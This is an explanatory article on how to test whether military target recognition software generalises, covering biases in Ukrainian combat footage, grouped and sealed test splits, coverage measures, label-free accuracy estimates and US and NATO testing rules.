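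Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. His estimate is less optimistic than the ministry's, but both could be correct, because he was talking about attack drones and the ministry was talking about software that analyzes video. The article presents Maven's 60 percent figure as support for his claim, but that figure is not about camouflage.

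A separate score for camouflaged vehicles would help settle such questions. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set built for this purpose, with 93 photographs of vehicles under foliage, 141 under nets and 69 under multispectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor. Most are ground-level close-ups from the web in which the vehicle is generally still clearly visible. They test whether software can tell similar types apart under a net, which is a different and probably easier task than finding a hidden vehicle from a drone. The sets are also small, so an accuracy of 80 percent on the 69 multispectral images would have a margin of error of more than nine percentage points.

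### What combat footage mends and what it leaves open

Combat footage avoids several of the problems with replicas and simulators. It shows the opponent's own vehicles, with their cages, nets, mud and damage, and developers don't have to guess how wet soil or a hedge looks to the camera. The footage also comes from a variety of real cameras. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian drones as modular, with sensors and other parts that crews can swap.

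But all of this data comes from one war. Kant told DefenseScoop that buyers get "every weather condition, every terrain type", which can't be true because Ukraine has no jungle or sand desert. In *The Combat Data Market*, the newsletter writer ghostfleet warns buyers not to "confuse Ukrainian validation with universal validation". The British partnership may soon face this problem. According to Antoniuk, its first product will probably protect a military base in Britain from protesters and spies. Whatever sensors the product uses, people near the base are unlikely to look or behave like infantry at the front, so a score on Ukrainian data would not predict how often it raises false alarms at the base.

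The labels are harder to trust than those from a test range, where the testers parked the vehicles themselves. In combat footage a fire or explosion can confirm that an object was a vehicle, but most objects in most frames have no such confirmation, and nobody checks on the ground that an apparently empty hedge is not hiding a vehicle. Half a million hours of footage would contain 1.8 billion frames even at one frame a second. People can't have checked them all, so the labels probably cover only a selection or come partly from other software. A test against software-made labels would count a new system as correct when it repeated the older software's mistakes.

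Footage also over-represents vehicles that are easy to find. In a hypothetical sector with 100 vehicles, 60 stand in the open and 40 under nets. Drone crews find 54 of those in the open and 10 of those under nets, and these 64 become the test set. Software that recognises 90 percent of vehicles in the open and 30 percent of those under nets would score about 81 percent on this set, but would recognise only 66 percent of all 100 vehicles. The gap could be wider, since the 30 vehicles the crews missed under nets were probably better hidden than the 10 they found.

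Strike videos may add a further bias. An operator steers towards the target, so it tends to sit near the middle of the picture and grow larger. Software could learn to rely on this, much as networks can exploit the centred vehicles in MSTAR. If crews mostly save video from flights on which they found something, the collection will also contain too little empty ground to measure false alarms.

The footage also goes out of date quickly. Deborah Fairlamb, an investor in Ukrainian defence companies, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's advantage comes from constantly updating its data (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*). Shelling changes the landscape and the Russians change their equipment, so an archive from 2023 may already be a poor test of systems for use in 2026. The problem is worse for foreign partners, who receive footage after a delay that protects Ukrainian soldiers.

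## Methods for checking whether a system generalises

Testers can use past combat footage to find out how well a system copes with change, even though the footage may not represent future battlefields well. They can choose test images that differ from the training images in a known way, or check whether a good score came from something other than the vehicles.

### Holding out whole groups

The easiest check is a grouped split, which needs no new images. The tester sorts the existing images by site, vehicle, sensor or season and moves whole groups into the test set. A random split, by contrast, usually puts pictures of the same vehicle on the same ground into both the training set and the test set. With five sites, for example, the tester trains five networks, each on four sites, and tests each network on the site it was not trained on.

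The way testers group data before splitting it has to match the claim they want to make about the system. Holding out vehicles measures performance on new vehicles in familiar places, and holding out sites measures performance on familiar vehicles in new places. If both will be new in use, the tester has to hold out both at once. Frames from one flight must stay in the same split because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The validation set needs the same grouping, since developers who choose between versions using random images will tend to pick the one most closely fitted to the training sites.

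A bad result is a score far below the random split's, as on ATRNet-STAR, where the score fell from 96.4 to 33.6 percent. Part of the drop can come from having fewer training images. To measure that part, the tester trains another network on the same number of images, drawn from all the groups, and runs it on the same test images.

Results can also depend on which side of a split is used for training. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise aircraft in images of Southern California and did worse in Northern California. A classifier trained on the northern images did no worse in the south. The southern set was larger, with about 22,000 images against 10,000, according to *Certification in Operational Environments* (2020), a presentation from SERC, a US systems engineering research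 centre. A tester who only trained on the northern images and tested on the southern ones would have concluded that the region made no difference.

A good result applies only to the kinds of groups in the collection. Five sites within an hour's drive of each other may share the same soil and camera crew. Groups can also differ in several ways at once. If the collectors visited one site in summer and the other in winter, nobody can tell whether a drop in performance comes from the place or the season. For predicting performance at new places, five sites are a sample of five, however many images each one supplies.

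### Tests by a separate team

Developers who run their own grouped split know what is in it and can keep adjusting the software until the score improves. In a sequestered test, a separate team records and labels the images, runs the developers' software on them using its own computers, and gives the developers a score but not the images. Before the test, both sides agree on the software version, the list of target types, the confidence threshold and the rules for counting a hit.

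The team also has to limit the number of attempts. In the earlier tuning example, the best of 100 equally good versions looked about 3.5 points better than it was, and the best of five would still look about 1.6 points better. Readers can allow for this if the team publishes all five scores.

In a single-blind test, such as the one Camus and colleagues ran, the people who train the software never see the test data. The people who label the images can also bias the results. An analyst who has just watched the software mark a bush as a tank may start to see a tank there, so labellers should work without seeing the software's answers. This matters most for combat footage, because nobody can visit the site to check what the object was.

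A score far below the developers' own can have a trivial cause, such as image files with a different brightness scale. The team can rule this out by giving the developers a few unscored sample images in the test format.

If a system scores well on a sealed test set, which its developers have not seen, the score is unlikely to come from tuning to the test images. But if the testers take those images from the developers' own collection, a network that has learned to recognise the grass around the vehicles instead of the vehicles themselves will still pass. A sealed set also becomes less useful over time, because every detailed report of failures gives the developers some information about the images, and the opponent keeps changing its vehicles.

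### Control tests

A control test checks whether software could have achieved its score without recognising the vehicle. The tester covers the vehicle in every image with a square of fixed size, trains a new network on what remains, and scores it. With ten equally common types, guessing is right 10 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 3.4 points on 300 independent test images. A score of 20 percent would therefore be clear evidence that the surroundings reveal the type, and the score on MSTAR was 73 percent.

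An even simpler check for flaws in the data collection is to train a classifier on only the average brightness of each image, or only the date and time in its file. If the classifier does better than guessing, the collectors probably recorded different types of target under different conditions.

The tester should report the results of controls separately for each vehicle type, because an average can hide differences between types. In the Shapley analysis of MSTAR by Li and colleagues, the target region supplied an average of 45 percent of the contributions in the network A-ConvNet. But for the four types with the least contrast between vehicle and clutter, the target region's contribution was negative, so revealing the vehicle tended to lower the network's score for the correct type.

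If accuracy with the vehicle hidden is close to guessing, the surroundings in that collection contain little that the network can use. The control cannot detect whether the network relies on the wrong part of the vehicle, such as a toolbox on the only T-72 in the collection, because the square covering the vehicle hides the toolbox too. It also doesn't measure how well the network performs when a tree covers half the hull.

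Disturbance curves help with that last question. The tester adds increasing noise, blur or concealment, or moves the vehicle further from the centre of the image, and plots accuracy at each step. Testing at only one step can mislead. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. Rotating the digits by 15 degrees lowered accuracy only from 99 to 95 percent, which alone would have suggested that the network was robust, but accuracy fell to 75 percent at 30 degrees and 44 percent at 45 degrees.

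A steep fall in accuracy within the range of disturbance that the sensor will meet is a bad result. Two systems with equal scores on clean images can lose accuracy at very different rates as the disturbance increases, which gives a buyer a reason to prefer one of them. Beyond some point the disturbance destroys the information needed to recognise the target, so it helps to have trained analysts classify the same images for comparison.

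A flat curve shows that the system tolerates that one artificial disturbance. Blur from a filter may differ from blur caused by a vibrating aircraft, and real disturbances often occur together. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) addresses combined disturbances by dividing each cause of camera degradation into a few levels and making every possible combination a requirement that the software has to meet.

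### Coverage of combinations

The number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test them all. Engineers who test ordinary software also face this problem, and they have found that interactions between a small number of components cause nearly all failures. They therefore make sure that every pair of settings occurs in at least one test. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that combinations matter for AI too, because several conditions often contribute to an accident. In one of their examples, a camera failed to recognise a white truck against its background.

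Pairwise coverage is the share of all possible pairs of conditions that appear in a set of images. In an invented example, the ground is grass or snow, the vehicle stands in the open or under a net, and the camera points down at a low or steep angle. That makes 12 possible pairs. The training images show open vehicles on grass from both angles, netted vehicles on grass from a low angle, and open vehicles on snow from a low angle. The test images show open and netted vehicles on snow from a low angle, and open vehicles on grass from a steep angle.

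| Factors | Pairs in training | Pairs in the test | In the test only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground and concealment | grass–open, grass–net, snow–open | grass–open, snow–open, snow–net | snow–net |
| Ground and angle | grass–low, grass–steep, snow–low | grass–steep, snow–low | none |
| Concealment and angle | open–low, open–steep, net–low | open–low, open–steep, net–low | none |

The training images contain nine of the 12 pairs, a coverage of 75 percent, although every single condition occurs in them. To compare two sets of images, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure called set difference coverage:

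set difference = pairs in the test but not in training / pairs in the test

One of the eight test pairs, a net on snow, does not occur in the training data, so the difference is 1/8, or 12.5 percent. The measure depends on direction. Two of the nine training pairs, grass with a net and grass at a low angle, do not occur in the test data, so the reverse difference is 2/9, or about 22 percent.

Counting pairs of conditions reduces the 460,800 combinations in ATRNet-STAR to 4,642 different pairs. Since each image shows one of 40 types from one of 72 viewing angles, a set that covers all the pairs needs at least 40 × 72 = 2,880 images. That is enough to look for gaps in a collection, but far too few to measure accuracy for each pair.

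The results from the California aircraft images fit the idea. The northern images contained 93 percent of the possible pairs and the southern ones 83 percent, according to Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in slides also called *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. The northern set included 98 percent of the pairs found in the south, while the southern set included only 88 percent of those found in the north. Only the classifier trained on the northern images, which had the better coverage, transferred without loss. But this is a single pair of regions, and a measure with no predictive value would have had an even chance of favouring the right classifier.

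Cody and colleagues ran a more detailed test on images of digits. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map that another network made by compressing the images. They counted an image as uncovered if it combined two factor values that never appeared together in the training images.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs missing from training | Training pairs missing from test | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
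|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

The network did much worse on uncovered images at every angle, so coverage is a good way to pick out difficult test cases, but it predicts overall accuracy poorly. The share of test pairs missing from training, which should matter most, stayed between 5 and 10 percent while accuracy fell from 95 to 17 percent. At 90 degrees, most images counted as covered, yet the network got four out of five of those wrong. Only the reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the test set, rose steadily as accuracy fell.

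Rotation was not among the four factors, and the map region was the only one that changed with it. Without the map region, Cody and colleagues found no link between coverage and error. A military collection has the same weakness. If nobody records soil moisture or drone cages, coverage can be 100 percent even if no image shows wet ground or a cage.

Testers can find out by experiment which factors to record. Lanus and Freeman describe a method that leaves one combination of factor values out of the training set, trains a network from scratch, and compares its performance on test images with and without that combination. The training set stays the same size throughout. On satellite images of aircraft, landscape type, hour of day and image resolution affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the satellite's viewing angle affected neither.

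The slides report p-values for these effects. If researchers test five factors and want at most a 5 percent risk of any false finding, a simple correction requires a p-value below 0.01 for each. Landscape and hour of day pass easily (0.0002 to 0.003), but resolution (0.02 to 0.03) and season (0.04 for recall) do not. Viewing angle showed no effect, but this may hold only for the angles in that collection, and it certainly doesn't carry over to radar.

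A pair that occurs once in training counts as covered, although a network may need many examples to learn from it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often each combination occurs. In a pilot study with several older types of classifier, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered and sometimes raised performance, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that the usefulness of coverage depends heavily on the data set. Coverage is therefore most useful for identifying which combinations are missing, and a high percentage gives little assurance by itself.

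### Synthetic images as a probe

Some missing combinations are too rare or too dangerous to photograph. A simulator can produce them, and it can also change one factor while keeping everything else the same, which is almost impossible outdoors. Hofmeijer and colleagues call this use of synthetic images a probe. For example, the tester renders the same vehicle in the same place under five levels of fog and runs the finished software on each version. Because only the fog differs, any change in the output comes from the simulated fog.

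Hofmeijer and colleagues found much less research on testing with synthetic images than on training with them. They cite Van Breugel and colleagues, whose generated test images improved accuracy estimates for groups with few real examples. In another study they reviewed, simulated tests of object detectors reproduced many of the trends seen in real tests. Hofmeijer and colleagues caution that conclusions from such tests depend on how faithful the simulation is.

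The tester can check this wherever measured images exist. Suppose measured accuracy is 90 percent in the open and 70 percent at the edge of a wood. The tester simulates both conditions with the same vehicles and angles and runs the same software. If simulated accuracy falls from 95 to 76 percent, the simulation overstates accuracy in both conditions but gets the loss about right, at 19 points instead of 20, and the probe has passed one check. If it falls only to 92 percent, the simulated trees reduce accuracy too little, and a simulated test with nets and trees together would be worthless. As in the comparison of a replica with a real tank, 100 independent measured images in each condition give the measured loss a margin of error of about 11 points.

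Repeating the check with several networks is better, because a simulator may reproduce the loss correctly for one by chance. None of the networks should have been trained on images from that simulator, since they would already be fitted to its peculiarities.

A large drop in performance in a probe that has passed these checks is a warning worth following up with real images. A small drop is weaker evidence that the system generalises, because a simulator that reproduces the effect of trees may still get snow or hot exhaust wrong, and it can vary only what its designers included. Varying one factor at a time also misses combined effects, but a simulator can test combinations with little extra effort.

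### Estimating accuracy without labels

Once a system is in use, developers have many unlabelled images and would like to estimate its accuracy from those alone. The simplest estimate is the software's average confidence, but this is too high when the software is overconfident, as it was in the Air Force test of 2021.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes average thresholded confidence, a method that requires only that the order of the confidence values be informative. Suppose a network is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled validation images. The tester sets the confidence threshold so that exactly 100 of these images fall below it, whether or not they are the ones the network got wrong. If 350 of 1,000 unlabelled field images fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy in the field is 65 percent.

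Garg and colleagues tried this on many collections and compared the estimates with the true accuracy. The average error was 0.8 points for new photographs of the everyday objects in ImageNet and 2.7 points for satellite images. It rose to between 6.6 and 18.3 points when the test contained new kinds of a familiar class, such as breeds of dog missing from the training images. An opponent's new version of a known tank poses a similar problem.

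Testers can also estimate the error rate on field images from how often networks disagree. In the basic method, the tester trains two networks on the same images with different random starting values and uses the share of field images on which they disagree as the estimate. This estimate is too low when both networks make the same mistake. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, expect such shared mistakes when the networks have the same design and training data.

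Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement in a more indirect way. They take a large set of networks and measure how often each pair agrees on the developers' test images and on the unlabelled new images. After a transformation of the percentages, the results often lie on a straight line. When they do, the accuracies of the individual networks lie on almost the same line:

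Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new images) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on test images) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The tester obtains a and b from the agreement results, which require no labels for the new images. For the satellite images, a was 0.954 and b was −0.121, so a network that scored 60 percent on the test images should score 54.8 percent on the new ones. The line through the true accuracies gives 53.1 percent.

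The tester can check this method by seeing whether the points form a line. The points did not form a line for images of cancer tissue or of animals photographed by automatic cameras, and the average errors of the best version were about 5 points there, compared with 1.3 for the satellite images. The tester doesn't have to train hundreds of networks, since versions of one network saved during a single training run gave errors of 2 to 4 points.

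However, the line is an observed pattern that nobody has fully explained, and it could fail to hold when the data include decoys. If every network classifies an inflatable tank as a real one, their agreement is perfect even though they are all wrong.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every kind of change. An invented example shows why. Suppose software reports "tank" for every bright image and "truck" for every dark one. In the labelled test, half the vehicles are tanks and half are trucks, and 90 percent of the tanks and 30 percent of the trucks look bright. The software is right 80 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the images are bright.

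In the field, 84 percent of the images are bright. This could be because tanks have become more common but look the same as before. Tanks then make up 90 percent of the vehicles, and accuracy rises to 88 percent. Or the light may have changed, while bright images still contain three tanks for every truck and dark images seven trucks for every tank. Accuracy is then 77 percent. The unlabelled images are identical in both cases, so an accuracy estimate based on them alone can be right in at most one case. The tester needs other information to determine which kind of change took place.

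According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers have mainly studied methods for checking generalisation under strong assumptions about where the change in the data comes from. A common assumption is that the mix of images changes but the correct answer for any given image does not.

In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how far each method's estimate was from the true error rate on 18 tests. The table shows five of the methods. Optimal transport measures how much probability must move to turn the network's outputs into a reference distribution of labels. The new method, FRAP, combines the network's answers with those of CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions.

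| Method | Average over 18 tests | Satellite images | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 points | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Disagreement of two networks | 14.9 points | 6.0 | 25.1 |
| Thresholded confidence | 8.5 points | 2.3 | 13.8 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 6.7 points | 8.8 | 13.8 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 points | 3.4 | 12.4 |

FRAP had the smallest average error but was the best method in only six of the 18 tests. For handwritten digits, plain average confidence was far better than the more elaborate methods in the table. Without labels, a tester would not have known which method to trust. The information from CLIP also seems to contribute little. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP's outputs with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below that of thresholded confidence. CLIP may contribute even less for radar images,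 which look very different from ordinary photographs.

Zang and colleagues studied radar detectors that classify raw echoes rather than images. They show that average confidence tends to overstate performance when the clutter changes. Their own method estimates performance by comparing the detector's outputs with the share of targets and clutter in the training data, and on measured radar data it was more accurate than the earlier methods they tried. It can mislead in military use, however, if targets are much rarer in the field than in training. If half the training echoes contain targets but only one field echo in a hundred does, even a perfect detector's outputs will differ greatly from the training labels.

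*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) scores detectors that draw boxes by slightly altering each image several times and measuring how well the boxes overlap. On two collections of ordinary photographs and street scenes, the score agreed more than 90 percent of the time with standard measures that use labels. But a detector that draws the same box around a rock in every version of an image will also score highly.

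These estimates are most useful as warnings. If estimated accuracy falls suddenly, that is a good reason to label a few hundred new images. A steady estimate does not justify stopping labelling, because these methods are least reliable for the changes most dangerous to an army, such as decoys and new vehicle types.

### Unfamiliar images and unknown types

An accuracy estimate describes a whole batch of images, but an operator also needs to know when to distrust a single answer. Out-of-distribution detection software scores each image by how much it differs from the training data and passes the images that differ most to an analyst. Garg and colleagues describe several ways to compute the score, including the network's confidence and how much the answers of several networks vary.

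To test such software, the tester withholds some vehicle types from training and sets the threshold on known types, for example so that the software accepts 95 percent of them. The two error rates that matter are the share of known targets the software rejects and the share of unknown targets it accepts. The usual tests on MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR measure neither, since they contain only known types. The older test problems by Wise and colleagues are closer to this method because they include a truck and a bulldozer that the software should reject.

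When the software accepts a vehicle of an unknown type, it gives it a wrong name. The share of accepted vehicles misnamed in this way depends on how common unknown types are. Suppose the software accepts 95 percent of vehicles of known types and 20 percent of vehicles of unknown types. If 100 of 1,000 vehicles are of unknown types, it accepts 875 vehicles, of which 20, or 2 percent, are of unknown types. If 500 are of unknown types, it accepts 575, of which 100, or 17 percent, are of unknown types. A street full of civilian vehicles is closer to the second case.

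A high acceptance rate for unknown types is a bad result, especially for types that resemble a target. Testers can easily get a good result by choosing unknown types that look nothing like the known ones. Rejecting a bulldozer does not show that the software would reject a school bus or an allied tank. The tester should therefore withhold each type from training in turn and report the highest acceptance rate as well as the average.

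Testers should report results for unfamiliar conditions separately from results for unknown vehicle types. The software may correctly recognise a T-72 in snow even though none of its training images showed snow, and rejecting that image only adds to the analyst's work. An image may also resemble the training images but show a type of tank that was not among them.

Software can detect some unfamiliar conditions without analysing the image, by comparing the depression angle, time and place supplied by the aircraft's instruments with its training records. Shaya proposed this for angles. Slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman extend the idea to combinations of conditions, with an alert for human oversight whenever the system operates under a combination its training data doesn't cover. This method can't detect conditions that the instruments don't measure, such as whether a vehicle is under a net or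 made of rubber.

### A plan for 2,000 images from two sites

Suppose a developer has 2,000 radar images of four vehicle types, with five vehicles of each type. For each vehicle, 50 images show it on grassland in summer and 50 show it on snow-covered fields in winter. Each set of 50 has 25 images taken at a depression angle of 15 degrees and 25 at 30 degrees.

Before development starts, a separate team seals all the images of one vehicle of each type, 400 in total. The developers keep 16 vehicles and 1,600 images. They first test on a random split, then hold out one vehicle of each type at a time. For the hardest test, they train on the 600 images of 12 vehicles at one site and test on the other four vehicles at the other site. They repeat this with the sites swapped and with different vehicles held out. A comparison network is trained on 600 images of the same 12 vehicles, taken from both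 sites.

The developers also repeat the random and site splits with the vehicles hidden, and train networks with one type left out. When everything is final, the separate team runs the software once on the sealed images. The results in the table are invented. Random guessing among four types would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Test | Result | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 97% | The software recognises further images of these 16 vehicles at these sites |
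| New vehicles, both sites in training | 88% | It recognises other vehicles of these types at these sites |
| The same with only 600 training images | 84% | None alone; it is the comparison for the next test |
| New vehicles, new site | 61% | Moving between these two sites and seasons costs about 23 points |
| Vehicle hidden, random split | 55% | The surroundings reveal the type, so the 97% may be partly due to them |
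| Vehicle hidden, new site | 27% | Those clues do not carry over, so the 61% comes mostly from the vehicles |
| One type missing from training | Accepts 60% of its images | The software cannot be trusted where other vehicle types are present |
| Sealed vehicles, both sites | 85% | There is no sign of severe tuning |

If accuracy varies between vehicles with a standard deviation of 12 points, the 88 percent accuracy measured on 16 vehicles has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the 85 percent measured on four sealed vehicles has a margin of about 19. The sealed test could therefore reveal only a large problem.

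The evidence is even weaker for new sites. Suppose the 61 percent is the average of 66 percent in one direction and 56 percent in the other. Treated as a sample of two sites, that average has a margin of error of 64 points, so the true figure could be almost anything. With five sites and the same spread, the margin would be about 9 points. The developer should spend any further money on new sites, even if each one supplies only a few hundred images.

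A coverage count shows which other claims the data cannot support. Suppose the army expects to meet the four types on grass, on snow and in woodland, with and without nets, at both depression angles. That makes 44 pairs of conditions, and the collection contains 28 of them. All 16 missing pairs involve woodland or nets. A probe with simulated nets could suggest how serious that gap is, but the collection has no measured images of nets to check it against. It also has no images of empty ground, so the developer cannot make claims about false alarms.

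## What official rules and expert reviews ask of test data

A developer with 2,000 images from two sites could leave out the harder splits and report only the 97 percent from the random one. Whether an armed force may accept that figure depends on its rules. In the United States, two published documents matter most. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets policy for weapons that choose their own targets or help an operator choose them. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI, which means testing a complete system in conditions like those in which it will be used. According to slides by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set the requirements, and guidebooks explain how to meet them.

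NATO's far shorter counterpart, adopted in 2021, consists of six principles for the responsible use of AI. The principle on reliability calls for well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life.

| Requirement | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 | NATO principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative test data | No separate clause | Yes, most firmly for the test set that developers never see | No separate clause |
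| Realistic conditions | Yes, including enemy countermeasures | Yes | Only testing within the defined uses |
| Validated stand-ins | No clause | For simulations, but no clause on replica vehicles | No clause |
| Retesting after a change | Yes | Yes, when criteria set by the programme are met | Testing throughout the system's life |
| Minimum accuracy or maximum error rate | None | None | None |

The US Navy and other test organisations have separate procedures for validating stand-ins, which partly fill the gap on replica vehicles, but the missing numbers are harder to make up for.

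### How much confidence is sufficient

The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works in realistic environments against an enemy who adapts. It defines failure to include failures caused by decoys and unexpected battlefield situations. A test on clean, uncovered vehicles in one field would be hard to defend under that wording.

The previous version required the Pentagon to "ensure" such performance. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also closer to what testing can achieve, since no finite number of test images can guarantee performance. But confidence means little without a stated error rate. If software makes no mistakes on 300 independent images, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent, but only 26 percent confident that it is below 0.1 percent. The directive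 doesn't specify which error rate a weapon must meet. It has the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so numbers may exist in unpublished documents.

The directive also requires the Pentagon to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. This standard is less strict than reducing the risk as far as possible.

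The directive may not cover much target recognition software, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It covers a recogniser inside a missile, but probably not the same network marking tanks on an analyst's screen, even if a commander orders a strike based on those markings. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

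The testing rules cover both autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further help from an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval, and neither do certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack.

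### The manual's four data sets

The manual is much more specific about data. It distinguishes four sets, and only the last is what researchers call a sequestered test set.

| Data set | Purpose | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model | Yes |
| Validation | Tuning the model, with data from the same population as the training set | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model, possibly with data from that same population | Yes |
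| Independent test | Judging operational performance | No |

The manual says that the training, validation and test sets "should be operationally representative". It uses "will" instead of "should" for the independent set, and "will" is normally binding in such documents. The glossary doesn't define "operationally representative", so the test agency has to decide how closely the data must match the battlefield.

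The independent set must have "no common instance" with the others. This is a weak safeguard on its own, because the standard MSTAR test set would satisfy it despite showing the same vehicles as the training set, and so would a random split of neighbouring views. The manual closes this loophole by also requiring new examples from outside the training distribution, to demonstrate robustness to changing conditions. However, it does not specify how many such examples there must be or how they must differ, so a programme could add a few snowy images to a thousand familiar ones and still claim to comply.

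The independent set may also contain real data, synthetic data or both. Taken literally, this wording permits a test set with no measured images. Other clauses make this difficult, because testers must declare which data are synthetic, and any simulation that supplements live data needs formal validation. Even so, a validated simulator of tanks in open fields would provide little evidence of how well a system recognizes tanks in woodland.

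Some of the manual's less prominent clauses may do more good. The programme manager must give testers access to the training data and its metadata. Without that access, nobody could check whether the same vehicle or site appears in both the training and test data. Test plans must describe where the data came from and how well they cover the expected conditions. The test agency must define what makes a test adequate, and the manual's examples include how much the test data differ from the training data and whether they contain combinations of features found in the field. These examples are close to the coverage measures that Lanus and colleagues developed, but the manual doesn't set a required percentage.

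Plans must report accuracy, precision and recall. Precision depends heavily on how much clutter a test contains, so a test set with realistic vehicles but too little empty ground would give a misleading precision figure.

Testers must also collect evidence and "develop the rationale for system performance across the full space" of operations. Nobody can test every combination of conditions, but the word "rationale" allows testers to argue from tested conditions to untested ones. Reviewers should examine that argument.

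The manual applies mainly to supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. It covers ordinary vehicle classifiers, including those trained partly on generated pictures. It doesn't yet apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI systems.

Two Department of Defense guidebooks from 2025 cover the earlier tests done during development. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* covers AI in general. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* recommends continuous and adversarial testing, and certification for particular tasks. Certification by task suits target recognition well because software may be good enough to find vehicles in a desert but not to identify them in a town.

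### When a change requires a new test

The directive requires further testing of any change made to a weapon after its first operational test. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the environment that call for more tests. An autonomous weapon that already has senior approval needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those approved.

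A change that looks minor to an official can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. On ATRNet-STAR, for example, a new scene lowered accuracy far more than a new radar band did. Yet an official might not consider moving an approved weapon from farmland to the edge of a forest a substantial change. Measured loss of accuracy would be a better criterion, but measuring it requires labelled images from the new setting, so the need for a test may become apparent only after someone has collected them.

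Under the manual, programmes should write down in advance which events will trigger new tests. Testers must also support timely detection of data drift, meaning a change in the incoming data, and the ability to return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem. Drift detection can pick up a new sensor or a change of season but, as the decoy example showed, it can miss a change that leaves the images looking the same.

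In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's testing section, so the duty to test remains. But the senior review before fielding includes a check that the tests were realistic, and a waiver removes that check. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that, so parts of the 2023 wording may no longer apply. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. These are to be published only "where appropriate", and some may be classified. A separate plan for computing resources is supposed to include a test range for national security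 AI, if Congress provides the money.

### Duties on paper and practice

These documents set out what officials must do, but they don't show whether officials do it. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often officials have refused approval or what a test agency has accepted as representative. The manual also lets the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, approve exceptions for the programmes it oversees.

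In May 2025, five months after that office issued the manual, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff. Testing can continue because the armed services have their own test agencies, but fewer people outside the services are left to question a test plan. Judging whether a data set represents a battlefield also takes more expert time than checking that a plan exists.

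In mid-2026 a Senate panel approved rules on autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes provisions that would make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. If those details included test scores for each condition, lawmakers would have information that no public source now offers.

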